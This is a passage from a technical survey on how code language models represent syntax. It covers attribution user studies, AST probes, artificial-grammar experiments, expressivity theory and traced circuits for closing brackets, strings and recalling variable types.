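Most of these methods were tested in user studies. For ASTxplainer, 40 people answered surveys about different ways of displaying the scores. Of those who rated each display, 57% found a plain sequence of tokens useful, compared with 43% for a partial syntax tree and 50% for a complete one. The partial tree scored highest on readability, at 57%. These percentages are consistent with only six or seven people rating each display, which is too few to establish a ranking. In the ASTrust study, 27 participants generally found the displays useful.

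Of the 37 participants who gave valid responses in CodeQ's study, 84% thought the method could help interpret a model's output and 81% thought it could help infer causal relationships. Participants also picked the tokens they considered responsible for a prediction. The researchers compared these choices with CodeQ's using *Jaccard similarity*, the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. For example, if two people each choose five tokens and agree on one, the similarity is 0.11. The similarity between the participants' choices and CodeQ's was 0.074 for code completion and 0.306 for test generation.

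Palacio and colleagues interpret the low overlap as a gap between human and model reasoning. They state that this assumes CodeQ correctly reflects the model's decisions, and they support the assumption with earlier work that found greedy rationales more faithful than explanations based on gradients or attention. Without it, the overlap could be low because the model works differently from people or because CodeQ picked the wrong tokens. A high overlap would be just as ambiguous, since an explanation can match a developer's expectations and still be wrong about the model.

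The FeatureSHAP study, also with 37 participants, has this difficulty in measuring faithfulness. Participants rated whether the most strongly highlighted parts of an input mattered most to the output. The median was 4 out of 5 for both code generation and summarisation, but participants could not observe what the model had used. One worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well and ignored the rest. The researchers reply that the scores should support developers' judgement, not replace it.

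They also write that they cannot claim the scores match the model's internal decision process. They propose activation patching as future work, to check whether changing the activations for a high-scoring part alters the output as its score predicts.

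## Do models represent the grammar of the language they write?

ASTxplainer and ASTrust get their syntax trees from a parser, so their scores cannot show whether the model itself represents one. Early probes of code models recovered either single properties, such as a token's depth in the tree, or the tree's shape without its labels. In 2022, Hernández López and colleagues tried to recover the whole tree with AST-Probe.

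### Turning a tree into a list of numbers

A simple probe can predict numbers and labels but not a tree, so AST-Probe uses an encoding from earlier work on parsing English. The software first gives every branching node exactly two branches, adding filler nodes where necessary. For each pair of neighbouring tokens, it then records the height of the lowest node that contains both. For `w * (h + 1)` the result is:

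| Neighbouring tokens | `w` `*` | `*` `(` | `(` `h` | `h` `+` | `+` `1` | `1` `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Label | product | filler | parentheses | sum | filler | filler |

To rebuild the tree, one cuts the line at the largest number, then cuts each piece at its own largest number, and so on. The 6 separates `w` from the rest, the 5 separates `*` from the parenthesised part, and the last cut separates `+` from `1`. Only the ranking of the numbers matters. Another list labels any token that forms a construct by itself, such as `break`.

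The probe projects each token's hidden state, a vector of 768 numbers, onto a smaller *syntactic subspace*. If xᵢ is the hidden state of token i and B is the projection matrix, then

```
predicted height between tokens i−1 and i = ‖ B·xᵢ₋₁ − B·xᵢ ‖²
```

Two neighbouring tokens should therefore lie far apart in the subspace if their branches meet only near the top of the tree. To label the node where the branches meet, the probe takes the difference between the tokens' projections, compares it with a learned vector for each label, and picks the label that matches best. Training adjusts B and the label vectors but leaves the model unchanged. When a model splits a name into several tokens, the probe averages their vectors.

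For each of three programming languages, the researchers trained the probe on 20,000 code samples and tested it on 4,000. They compared five models with two baselines: CodeBERT's initial vectors, and CodeBERT with its layers set to random values. The table gives the F1 score at each model's best layer.

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, initial vectors | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
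| CodeBERT, random layers | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| CodeBERTa | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| RoBERTa | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| CodeT5 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| CodeBERT | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

Judging by the baselines, the probe can get about half of the top score from the identity of the tokens. The rest depends on something the models learned in training, but not necessarily from code. RoBERTa, which was trained on English text, did about as well as CodeBERTa, which was trained on code. Perhaps a model that can group English words into phrases can also group much of a Python line, with help from the punctuation. Even the best scores are well short of the 1.0 that a parser would get, so the probe did not recover the whole tree for a typical sample.

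Scores peaked in the middle layers, around the fourth or fifth of CodeBERT's twelve. The best subspaces had between 64 and 128 dimensions. Larger subspaces did worse, which the researchers attribute to the other information in the full vectors. Since the projection cannot stretch or shrink directions, the probe would compare the original vectors if the subspace had all 768 dimensions.

All of these hidden states came from networks that read the text on both sides of each token. Yin and colleagues studied Llama and Qwen models, which write from left to right, and found that the accuracy of a probe for node types dipped and then rose again in the higher layers. They suggest that the model needs the syntax again to produce valid output. This does not contradict the earlier result, because the two probes predict different things, but it is a reason not to assume that syntax is always found in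 the middle layers. Some relations are also harder to recover than others. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which probes recovered the links between syntax and identifiers poorly, and often did worse on larger models.

### Artificial grammars

In real code, a probe may rely on cues that merely accompany the structure. For example, a name like `self` usually comes first in a parameter list. The same concern applies to probes on English. *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which a probe recovered trees much less accurately when the sentences were grammatical but meaningless.

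Artificial grammars avoid this problem because their symbols have no meaning, and the researcher knows the true tree of every string. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on grammars with seven levels of symbols. Their harder grammars generate strings of up to 729 tokens using only the digits 1, 2 and 3. Here are four rules from one of them:

```
12 → 9 8
 9 → 3 3
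 8 → 1 2
 8 → 3 3 1
```

After `3 3 1`, a reader cannot yet tell whether the first two digits form a 9 or all three form an 8. Python rarely causes this difficulty, and its parser can settle the structure as it reads. Parsing these grammars, however, generally requires *dynamic programming*, which solves small subproblems, stores the results and combines them.

The stored results form a table. The entry DP(i, j, a) is 1 if symbol a can generate the tokens from position i+1 to position j, and 0 if it cannot. For a rule with two symbols on the right, the entries combine as follows:

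```
DP(i, j, a) = 1  if there is a rule a → b c and a position k between i and j
                 with DP(i, k, b) = 1 and DP(k, j, c) = 1
```

For the string `3 3 1 2`, the four rules give these entries:

| Entry | Tokens | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| DP(0, 2, 9) = 1 | `3 3` | 9 → 3 3 |
| DP(2, 4, 8) = 1 | `1 2` | 8 → 1 2 |
| DP(0, 4, 12) = 1 | `3 3 1 2` | 12 → 9 8 |
| DP(0, 3, 8) = 1 | `3 3 1` | 8 → 3 3 1 |

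If the four tokens form a 12, the first three entries make up its tree. The fourth is also correct but isn't part of that tree, because it leaves out the final 2. Allen-Zhu and Li call the entries in the final tree the "backbone" and looked for them in the models.

Their main models had the architecture of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and vectors of 768 numbers. The models learned only to predict the next digit and never saw a tree. A linear probe on the last layer then had to name the symbol above each token at every level. For the hardest grammar, its accuracy in per cent was:

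| Level of the tree | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with rotary positions | DeBERTa | Untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| just above the tokens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |
| second | 97.6 | 97.7 | 99.6 | 49.9 |
| third | 94.3 | 95.2 | 96.3 | 44.6 |
| fourth | 88.4 | 93.3 | 84.0 | 59.1 |
| just below the root | 85.9 | 94.2 | 77.5 | 68.6 |

The rotary version represents the distance between tokens in a newer way. DeBERTa, like CodeBERT, learns by filling in hidden tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that DeBERTa does worse near the root because it can usually fill a gap from the nearest twenty or so tokens without working out the larger structure.

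This probe could combine hidden states from the whole string. It needed those from later tokens because the start of a string does not determine which larger symbols its tokens belong to. But where a symbol ended, a probe that read only that position and its immediate neighbours was also accurate. In the example, the hidden state at the second 3 would therefore encode that a 9 had just ended.

The researchers also examined attention, subtracting the average attention between tokens at each distance because heads tend to favour certain distances whatever the content. After this subtraction, the last token of one symbol attended most to the last tokens of the nearest earlier symbols. Dynamic programming needs such links. For example, to combine the 9 and the 8 into a 12, the model has to read at the fourth digit what it stored at the second.

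Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the models use an algorithm similar to dynamic programming, though they say it is hard to tell which of the many possible versions. One of their comparisons is a reason for caution about the attention evidence. They trained a variant whose heads could only average the preceding tokens over fixed windows, so its attention could not favour the ends of symbols. The probe still identified the symbol just below the root 93.5% of the time. On the hardest grammar, this variant also predicted the next token better than standard GPT-2, though not as well as a version with relative positions. A model can therefore encode most of the tree without the attention pattern, although the pattern may help it learn such a grammar.

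### What transformers can recognise, and what they learn

Separate research examines whether a transformer could parse at all, whatever its training. *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) studies *recognition*, the task of deciding whether a complete string belongs to a language. An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long its input. A standard conjecture in complexity theory is that circuits of constant depth (the class TC⁰) cannot do everything that circuits of logarithmic depth (NC¹) can. If the conjecture is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can recognise every context-free language.

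Jerad and colleagues prove that two additions remove the limit. *Looping* runs a block of layers repeatedly, and *padding* adds blank tokens that serve as working space. For a string of N tokens, the following amounts are sufficient, up to constant factors:

| Context-free languages | Loops | Padding tokens |
|---|---|---|
| all | log N | N⁶ |
| unambiguous | (log N)² | N³ |
| unambiguous and linear | log N | N² |

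An unambiguous grammar gives each string at most one parse tree. If the grammar is also linear, each rule produces at most one symbol that can be expanded further.

The number of loops grows slowly because every tree contains a node whose removal leaves pieces at most half the original size. The model can check these pieces in parallel and divide each of them again, so doubling the length of the string adds only a constant number of steps. The padding grows much faster. For 100 tokens, N⁶ is a trillion and N³ is a million. The general method needs so much space because it has to cover every way of dividing the string. Parsers for programming languages usually rely on unambiguous grammars, so the second row is more relevant to code.

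Limiting how deeply a program can nest makes the problem easier. Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, construct transformers for grammars whose trees have a fixed depth, with the number of layers proportional to that depth. They measure error as one minus the admissible probability. Their grammars exclude recursion, so the three rules for `area` would need a separate copy of `sum` for each allowed level of parentheses.

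How well a model can parse also depends on its size. Zhao and colleagues construct a transformer that runs the Inside-Outside algorithm, which calculates how probable it is that each stretch of a sentence forms a phrase of each type. For an English grammar with 1,600 symbols and sentences of 25 words, this transformer would need about 50 layers, 1,600 heads per layer and vectors of 80,000 numbers. BERT has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and vectors of 768 numbers. A rougher version with 15 heads per layer gets an F1 score above 70% on English sentences, so a network of moderate size could plausibly do approximate parsing. Zhao and colleagues also prove that no method is better than this algorithm at filling in hidden words in text generated by such a grammar. Training on this task therefore favors computing something similar, and their probes of models trained on artificial text recovered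 some of the algorithm's probabilities.

All of these constructions establish what is *expressible*, meaning that some setting of the weights solves the task, but training may not find that setting. For example, Jerad and colleagues prove that a looped transformer without padding can evaluate Boolean formulas in which each operator follows its arguments. When they trained such models, the best of five reached 75% accuracy, against 67% for a model of fixed depth. Even on strings with a single type of bracket, which a fixed-depth transformer can recognise in theory, the best fixed-depth model they trained reached only 85%.

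A model can also do well on a task that it cannot solve in general. The impossibility result rules out a method that works for strings of every length, but a model that writes short functions may never process strings long enough for its method to fail. We therefore cannot infer from the theory how a particular code model handles syntax.

Researchers know less about how models learn a parsing method during training. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) notes that earlier work left open how this happens and how much data it requires. In *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026), transformers learned to predict the last token of four-token strings generated by random two-level grammars. They learned dense grammars one level at a time and sparse grammars in a single step. The order in which a model learns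 structure may therefore depend on the grammar as well as the network.

### Matching brackets without a stack

The attention evidence and many circuit studies depend on the assumption that one can recognise an algorithm from its parts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) challenge this assumption in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* using *Dyck languages*, which consist of correctly nested brackets of one or more types. These languages are simple but important because one can build every context-free language from a Dyck language by keeping only the strings that fit a simpler kind of grammar, then replacing or deleting symbols (*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, 2026).

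The textbook method for matching brackets uses a *stack*, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. A program adds each opening bracket to the stack and removes it when the matching closing bracket appears. After `( [ ]`, only `(` remains, so the next closing bracket has to be `)`. Earlier researchers had found attention heads in transformers that look back at the last unmatched opening bracket, as one might expect, but Wen and colleagues prove that a transformer can predict brackets optimally without this attention pattern.

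Their main theorem concerns two-layer transformers in which the first layer's output for each bracket depends only on the bracket's type and depth. The second layer has to satisfy a *balance condition*. In words, a matched pair must have no effect on later predictions, so the contributions of its two brackets have to cancel. In symbols:

```
( open(i, d) − close(i, d−1) )ᵀ · W_Kᵀ · W_Q · ( q₁ − q₂ ) = 0
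```

Here open(i, d) is the first layer's vector for an opening bracket of type i at depth d, and close(i, d−1) is its vector for the matching closing bracket, which is counted as one level shallower. W_K and W_Q are the matrices that produce the second layer's keys and queries. The vectors q₁ and q₂ belong to any two closing brackets from which the model might attend to earlier brackets. The equation requires the attention scores of an opening bracket and its match to differ by the same amount, whichever closing bracket the model attends from.

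For a matched pair of brackets to cancel, their attention scores must differ by a fixed amount. Suppose the closing bracket's value vector is twice as long as the opening bracket's and points the opposite way. The two cancel only if the opening bracket gets twice as much attention, so its score must be higher by log 2, or about 0.69, at every position that attends to the pair.

The proof that the condition is necessary uses very long strings. Suppose each matched pair leaves a small remainder r instead of cancelling. If the rest of the string contributes v, inserting β matched pairs makes the total v + βr, which the model rescales to a standard length. As β grows, the rescaled vector comes to depend only on r, and the information in v about which bracket is still open disappears. Without that information the model could not choose the right closing bracket, so r must be zero. The argument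 assumes that every bracket contributes something. Wen and colleagues also construct a model for which the condition is sufficient.

Stack-like attention can satisfy this condition, but so can *uniform* attention, in which a head gives every earlier token the same weight. All the scores are then equal, so the left side of the equation is zero. Such a model could match brackets by addition. In `( [ ]`, the first token adds a vector for a round bracket at depth 1, the second adds one for a square bracket at depth 2, and the third subtracts the square-bracket vector, leaving only the round bracket's. If several brackets remain open, the MLP can use the depths recorded in the sum to identify the innermost one. The model therefore tracks everything a stack would hold, even though its attention map is uniform.

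Another theorem shows that the warning about attention patterns also applies to weights. Any transformer can be approximated by setting some of the weights in a larger random transformer to zero. Two networks that behave quite differently can therefore share an identical weight matrix, and inspecting that matrix alone would not distinguish them.

These results show that unstructured solutions exist, but training might still tend to produce structured ones. To check, the researchers trained two-layer models with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and at most four levels of nesting. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most attention patterns did not resemble a stack. Across 40 random starting points, the average squared difference between two models' attention maps on one test string was 2.20 with position information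 and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random maps. When the researchers fixed the first layer in advance, the difference fell to 0.24, so constraining the network can make the learned patterns much more consistent.

The balance condition was more informative than the attention maps. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, the more a model violated the condition, the less accurate it tended to be. Adding a training penalty for violations improved accuracy at these lengths.

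A missing line between a closing bracket and its partner in a code model's attention map is therefore not evidence that the model has lost track of the brackets. Finding such a line is not enough to show that the model is tracking them either, because the effect of attention depends on the value vectors and on what later layers do with the result. Wen and colleagues object to methods that inspect one component in isolation. They do not claim that transformers are impossible to interpret, and they say their objection does not conflict with work that traces a whole circuit. The next section describes bracket circuits that researchers have traced in trained code models.

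### Does the model use what a probe finds?

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) also trained two-layer models with one head per layer, but on 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. Their models did learn a stack-like pattern, in which closing brackets in the second layer gave at least 98% of their attention to the matching opening bracket. This is compatible with the result from Wen and colleagues, who had shown only that the pattern is not required. The larger number of bracket types may favour looking up a single bracket over adding them all, but neither study tested this.

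Sharma and colleagues then tested which information the models used. In harder versions of the task, blocking attention to the correct opening bracket lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by about one point. Probes could also decode each token's depth and the distance between brackets in the tree. But removing the directions that encoded depth from the models' residual stream had almost no effect, and neither did removing only a few of the dimensions that encoded distance.

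Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, got the opposite result with a one-layer model. The strings interleaved several types of bracket, each balanced separately. Removing the main direction of a depth probe reduced the share of strings the model handled perfectly to almost zero, while removing random directions had no effect. But in this language, a closing bracket is allowed exactly when the depth for its type is above zero, so the output depends directly on depth. Singh also changed only the final hidden states, just before the model converts them to predictions. The experiment therefore shows that the last step uses this direction, but not that the model computes depth as a stack would.

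A successful probe, even one that does well against a control task, shows only that the activations contain information about the grammar, not that the model uses it. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), a study of code reasoning, points out that the model's later layers may be unable to extract information that an outside probe can.

The same question is open for AST-Probe, since Hernández López and colleagues found a syntactic subspace but did not remove it. One could delete such a subspace from a code-writing model's activations after `def area(w, h)` and measure the fall in admissible probability. A much larger fall than from deleting the same number of random dimensions would be evidence that the prediction depends on the subspace. If the probability barely changed, the model might still have used the information earlier. Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries and keys instead,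 and found that the depth and distance directions did help determine where the second layer attends.

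## How do models match brackets, close strings and recall a variable's type?

A probe cannot show whether a model uses the information it encodes, so researchers who want to explain how a model closes a bracket trace a circuit and work out what each component does. This is hard in an ordinary transformer because a single neuron often takes part in several unrelated computations. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts share neurons.

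Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to reduce this sharing by changing how the model learns. Their weight-sparse transformers have so few connections that a person can follow some computations by hand.

### Keeping most weights at zero

The models learn to predict Python code. Most of them have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers per token. Each training step ends by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The number of weights kept falls gradually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models about one in 1,000 stays nonzero. A neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries, or *channels*, of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many channels.

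A table that adjusts the logits based only on the last token is the one part of the model that stays dense, so that the sparse weights don't have to store common token pairs.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, so the researchers do not expect anyone to build a leading model this way. They hope to learn from small sparse models what to look for in dense ones.

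They wrote 20 tasks, each with a choice between two next tokens. Here are some of them:

| What decides the choice | Next token |
|---|---|
| the quotation mark that opened a string | `")` or `')` |
| whether a list is nested | `]]` or `]` |
| whether a variable holds a set or a string | `.add` or `+=` |
| whether the line is `while True` or `return True` | colon or new line |
| whether the code is inside a dictionary or a list | colon or comma |

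For each task, a pruning algorithm looks for the smallest circuit that can still do it. The algorithm treats every neuron, attention channel, and point where a layer reads or writes a residual channel as a *node*. A nonzero weight between two nodes is an *edge*. Each node has a switch, and switching it off freezes the node at its average activation over the training data, for all prompts and all token positions. The algorithm then minimises

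```
task loss + λ × number of nodes left on
```

where λ sets how much a smaller circuit is worth. A switch can only be on or off, so the algorithm uses a smooth approximation to work out which way to move it. The target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right token.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code and found that the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. They measured size by counting edges, so a simple mechanism spread across many neurons in the dense model would count as a large circuit.

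The researchers then chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day interpreting each one.

### Closing a string

The circuit for the quotation-mark task, which an earlier section used to illustrate activation patching, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps:

1. At the opening token, the first MLP layer computes two numbers. A *quote detector* is positive for either mark, while a *quote type* is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
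2. At the last token, an attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. It attends to the opening quote and copies the type to the position where the model predicts the closing one.

With invented numbers, the head might do this for `print("area`:

| Token | Attention score | Share of attention | Quote type |
|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 1.8% | 0 |
| `("` | 4 | 96.5% | 1 |
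| `area` | 0 | 1.8% | 0 |

The head outputs the average quote type, weighted by attention, which is about 0.96. If the prompt used a single quote, it would be about −0.96. A positive output favours `")` and a negative one favours `')`.

The head's query seems to be the same positive number whatever the last token is. Fixing it at a constant value on ordinary code raised the model's loss by 0.000026 per token, while removing the query altogether raised it by 0.000147, so the constant is a good but inexact approximation.

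The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The researchers think someone could have found the mechanism without knowing the task because there are so few connections to check. On ordinary code, one node is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, as expected. The researchers chose this node as a good example and say that some other nodes are less clear.

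### Counting opening brackets

In the second circuit, the model has to close a flat list such as `[1, 2` with one bracket, or a nested list such as `[[1, 2` with two. One might expect something like a stack, but the circuit takes an average:

1. Each opening bracket sets a few residual channels that mark it as one.
2. An attention head in layer 2 averages this marker over all the tokens so far and writes the result, the *depth signal*, to a single channel.
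3. A head in layer 4 compares the depth signal with a threshold and, if it is high enough, raises the probability of `]]`.

If the marker is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, then

```
depth signal = opening brackets so far / tokens so far
```

The layer 2 head gives every token almost the same weight, so a map of its attention would show almost no pattern. This is a practical example of the limit that Wen and colleagues proved for reading attention patterns.

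The threshold depends on an *attention sink*, a constant in the softmax total that can absorb attention without contributing anything to the output. The depth signal sets the head's query, so a stronger signal gives the text a higher score against the sink:

```
attention on the text = sum of e^score over tokens / (sum of e^score over tokens + e^sink)
```

Suppose the score at every token is 60 times the depth signal and the sink is 11. The table gives four invented cases.

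| Prompt | Opening brackets | Tokens | Depth signal | Score | Attention on the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 6 | 6% |
| nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 12 | 96% |
| longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.1 | 6 | 12% |
| flat list after a comment containing `[` | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 12 | 96% |

The circuit handles the first two correctly. The longer nested list has the same depth signal as the flat one, so the model would close it with a single bracket. The stray bracket in the comment would make the model close a flat list with two brackets.

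Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict both errors, then triggered them. Both the full model and the pruned circuit failed on long lists, and the failures closely followed the strength of the depth signal. Dense models of similar ability also failed on longer lists. This is some evidence that they average too, but a dense model could miss a distant bracket for other reasons, and the researchers did not trace the dense models' circuits.

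The description above is simpler than the circuit that pruning found. The researchers removed a layer 3 attention block that mostly amplified the same depth signal, and rescaled the signal to compensate. To check that the block was redundant, they replaced its contribution with a multiple of the layer 2 signal. This raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the contribution. They also left out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, which have 1,217 connections to the rest of the network, compared with 283 for the six channels they describe. They acknowledge that tracing this circuit without knowing the task would probably be difficult.

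### Recalling a variable's type

The third task begins with one of two assignments:

```python
current = set()     # later: current.add(...)
current = ""        # later: current += ...
```

When `current` appears again, the model has to continue with `.add` if it is a set and `+=` if it is a string. The information it needs is at the token `set()` or `""`, but nothing in that token identifies the variable. The model appears to solve this with a two-step lookup:

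1. At `set()` or `""`, a head in layer 4 looks at recent tokens and copies in the name `current`.
2. At the later `current`, a head in layer 6 searches for a position that holds the same name. It finds `set()` or `""` and copies the type from there.

This resembles an induction head, which also finds a token by what came just before it. The two heads use seven channels with 100 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues are less sure of this circuit than of the one for strings, and call such computations "partially interpretable". The lookup covers only a variable that gets its value directly. If the code contained `total = current`, finding the type of `total` would take another step. The next section covers such chains.

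### Does pruning find the circuit that the model uses?

To test their circuits, Gao and colleagues first froze every node outside the circuit, and the model could still do the task. They then froze only the circuit's nodes, and the full model's performance collapsed. The nodes are therefore enough to do the task, and the full model needs them. But a node could pass both tests and still do something different in the full model from what it does in the isolated circuit.

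The researchers concede that their circuits are not fully faithful under *causal scrubbing*, a stricter standard. If an explanation treats two activations as meaning the same thing, swapping them should not affect performance. If it treats a node as irrelevant, replacing the node's activation with its value from any other input should not affect performance either. Their models meet the first condition on only some tasks. The second condition is a stricter test than freezing nodes at their averages, and the researchers found it much harder to satisfy.

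They preferred averages to activation patching because patching can miss heads that the model needs. In one version of the variable task, the name differs between pairs of prompts but is the same within each pair. Patching between the two prompts in a pair leaves the name unchanged, so it cannot detect the heads that copy it. Using averages removes the name, which shows that the model needs those heads.

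In February 2026, a replication of the work gave more specific reasons for doubt. It trained weight-sparse models on simple English stories and tested them on tasks such as choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense one, as in the original study, and the circuits looked interpretable. The replication then applied pruning to a nonsense task, in which the "correct" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word a typical probability above 95%, compared with about ten nodes for a similar loss on the real pronoun task.

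A model would not have learned the nonsense rule from stories, so pruning must have put the circuit together from parts that do other things. Pruning can do this because choosing which of thousands of nodes to freeze is itself a kind of training. For example, if two nodes normally cancel each other, freezing one gives the other an effect it never has in the full model.

The circuits for sensible tasks also had problems. In the full model, one head attended strongly to the name when the model had to choose a pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every word, and the circuit worked only because the remaining value channels responded to names and almost nothing else. Another node responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the circuit.

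A third task shows how this could mislead someone about a model's behaviour. Each sentence had two names, and the pronoun had to match the first. The pruning data contained only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starting points, 77 reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used this opposite-gender rule and failed completely when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in those sentences, so it cannot have relied on that rule.

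The replication used English and did not re-examine the three Python circuits. It also froze nodes at zero instead of at their averages, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Its results cast the most doubt on the claim that sparse models have circuits 16 times smaller, because that number comes entirely from pruning. A stricter method may or may not reproduce it.

Other evidence supports the individual circuits. For strings, the researchers tested the constant query in the full model on ordinary code. For nested lists, they used the circuit to predict new errors, which the full model then made. A circuit assembled from unrelated parts by pruning would probably fail such a test. The evidence for the variable lookup is weaker because it comes mainly from inspecting the pruned circuit.

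### Interpreting one weight at a time

Another way to avoid the problem is not to prune at all. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* removes a single weight from the full model and records where the predictions change. A language model then writes up to 100 short Python conditions that might describe those places, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`". To score a condition, the software restores the weight only where the condition is true:

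```
recovery = 1 − (loss with weight restored there − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)
```

A recovery of 1 means the weight matters only in those places. The software also restores the weight everywhere else, which should recover almost nothing. It rejects conditions that are true at more than half of all tokens because they are too broad to explain much.

A weight counts as robustly interpretable if its condition scores at least 0.75 on average over ten new samples of text and is reliably better than an uninformative one. The study sampled weights from the MLP layers of four models:

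| Model | Training text | Robustly interpretable weights |
|---|---|---|
| sparse model of Gao and colleagues | Python | 15.0% |
| sparse model from the replication | simple stories | 9.6% |
| dense model from the replication | simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | general text | 0.4% |

These percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero. They support the idea that sparse training makes a network easier to interpret, and they don't rely on pruned circuits. But at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the Python model did not pass. Some may have a clear role that the conditions could not express. Most conditions tested a single token and few covered more than two or three neighbouring tokens, whereas a weight that tracks nesting depth might depend on a bracket fifty tokens earlier.

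A condition also describes when a weight matters but not what it computes. For example, one neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, and the method assigned separate conditions to its nine input weights, such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. These conditions describe the neuron's input in more detail, but they don't show what the rest of the network does with the result.

### From sparse models to dense ones

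Nobody will use weight-sparse models to write real software, so their circuits matter mainly if dense models work in similar ways. Gao and colleagues tested this by training a sparse model alongside a dense one with four layers. Small networks called *bridges* translate between the two models' activations before each attention and MLP block. The training loss is lower when a computation that switches from one model to the other partway through still gives the dense model's prediction.

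The researchers then changed a single channel in the sparse model and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense one. In one test, the prompt contained a double-quoted string, and they set the sparse model's quote-type channel to its value for a single quote. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In another test, the prompt ended in `return True`, and they altered a channel that marks lines needing a colon. The dense model became more likely to write a colon, but the effect was smaller.

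The dense model therefore has a direction in its activations that affects which quote it writes. The result does not show that the model computes this direction in the same two steps. The researchers describe the method as preliminary.

### Bracket errors in ordinary models

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, examined seven dense models directly and asked why they sometimes write the wrong number of closing brackets. Their prompts have this form:

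```python
#print the string 819
print(str(str(819
```

This line needs three closing brackets, and other versions need one, two or four. All seven models represent each of these endings as a single token, so closing the line always takes one prediction. The models were right at least 99% of the time when the line needed one or two brackets, but many failed when it needed three or four.

| Model | Three brackets | Four brackets | Heads reliable on at least two endings |
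|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% | 1 of 144 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | 2 of 384 |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | 4 of 720 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | 4 of 1,200 |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% | 2 of 1,024 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% | 7 of 1,024 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% | 4 of 1,024 |

Each attention head and MLP neuron adds a vector to the residual stream at the last token. The researchers applied the logit lens to each vector separately to see which of the four endings it promoted most. They counted a head or neuron as reliable on an ending if it gave the right token the highest score of the four in at least 70% of prompts.

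Most components that passed this test passed it for only one ending. In CodeLlama-7b, 27 heads were reliable on one ending, six on two, and one, the first head in layer 30, on all four. That head was right almost 100% of the time, while the whole model averaged 96%. It attended mainly to the first function name whose bracket was still open.

A neuron is limited because it can change only the size and sign of the vector it adds to the residual stream. The coefficient of one neuron in CodeLlama-7b averaged −1.04 when the line needed one closing bracket, which promoted `)`, and 1.29 when it needed four, which promoted `))))`. But a positive coefficient also promoted `)))`, because the same vector raises the scores of both tokens. Rai and colleagues call this *noisy promotion* and found it throughout the models, with no component promoting a token only when it was correct.

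They conclude that these models make errors because unreliable components outweigh reliable ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right ending is `))))`, and that reliable heads raise its logit by 2 relative to `)))` while the other components lower it by 3. The wrong ending then has the higher logit by 1. If we double the output of the reliable heads, they contribute 4 instead of 2, and the right ending has the higher logit by 1.

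In outline, the researchers corrected the errors by ranking attention heads and multiplying the outputs of the top ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. They ranked heads first by how many endings they were reliable on, then by how consistently and selectively they favoured the right token. Amplifying ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both three and four brackets. With 60 heads, every model except GPT-2 Small reached about 100% on all four endings. GPT-2 Small still failed on four brackets, and the researchers could not find out why. Amplifying neurons instead of heads had little or no effect in the smaller models.

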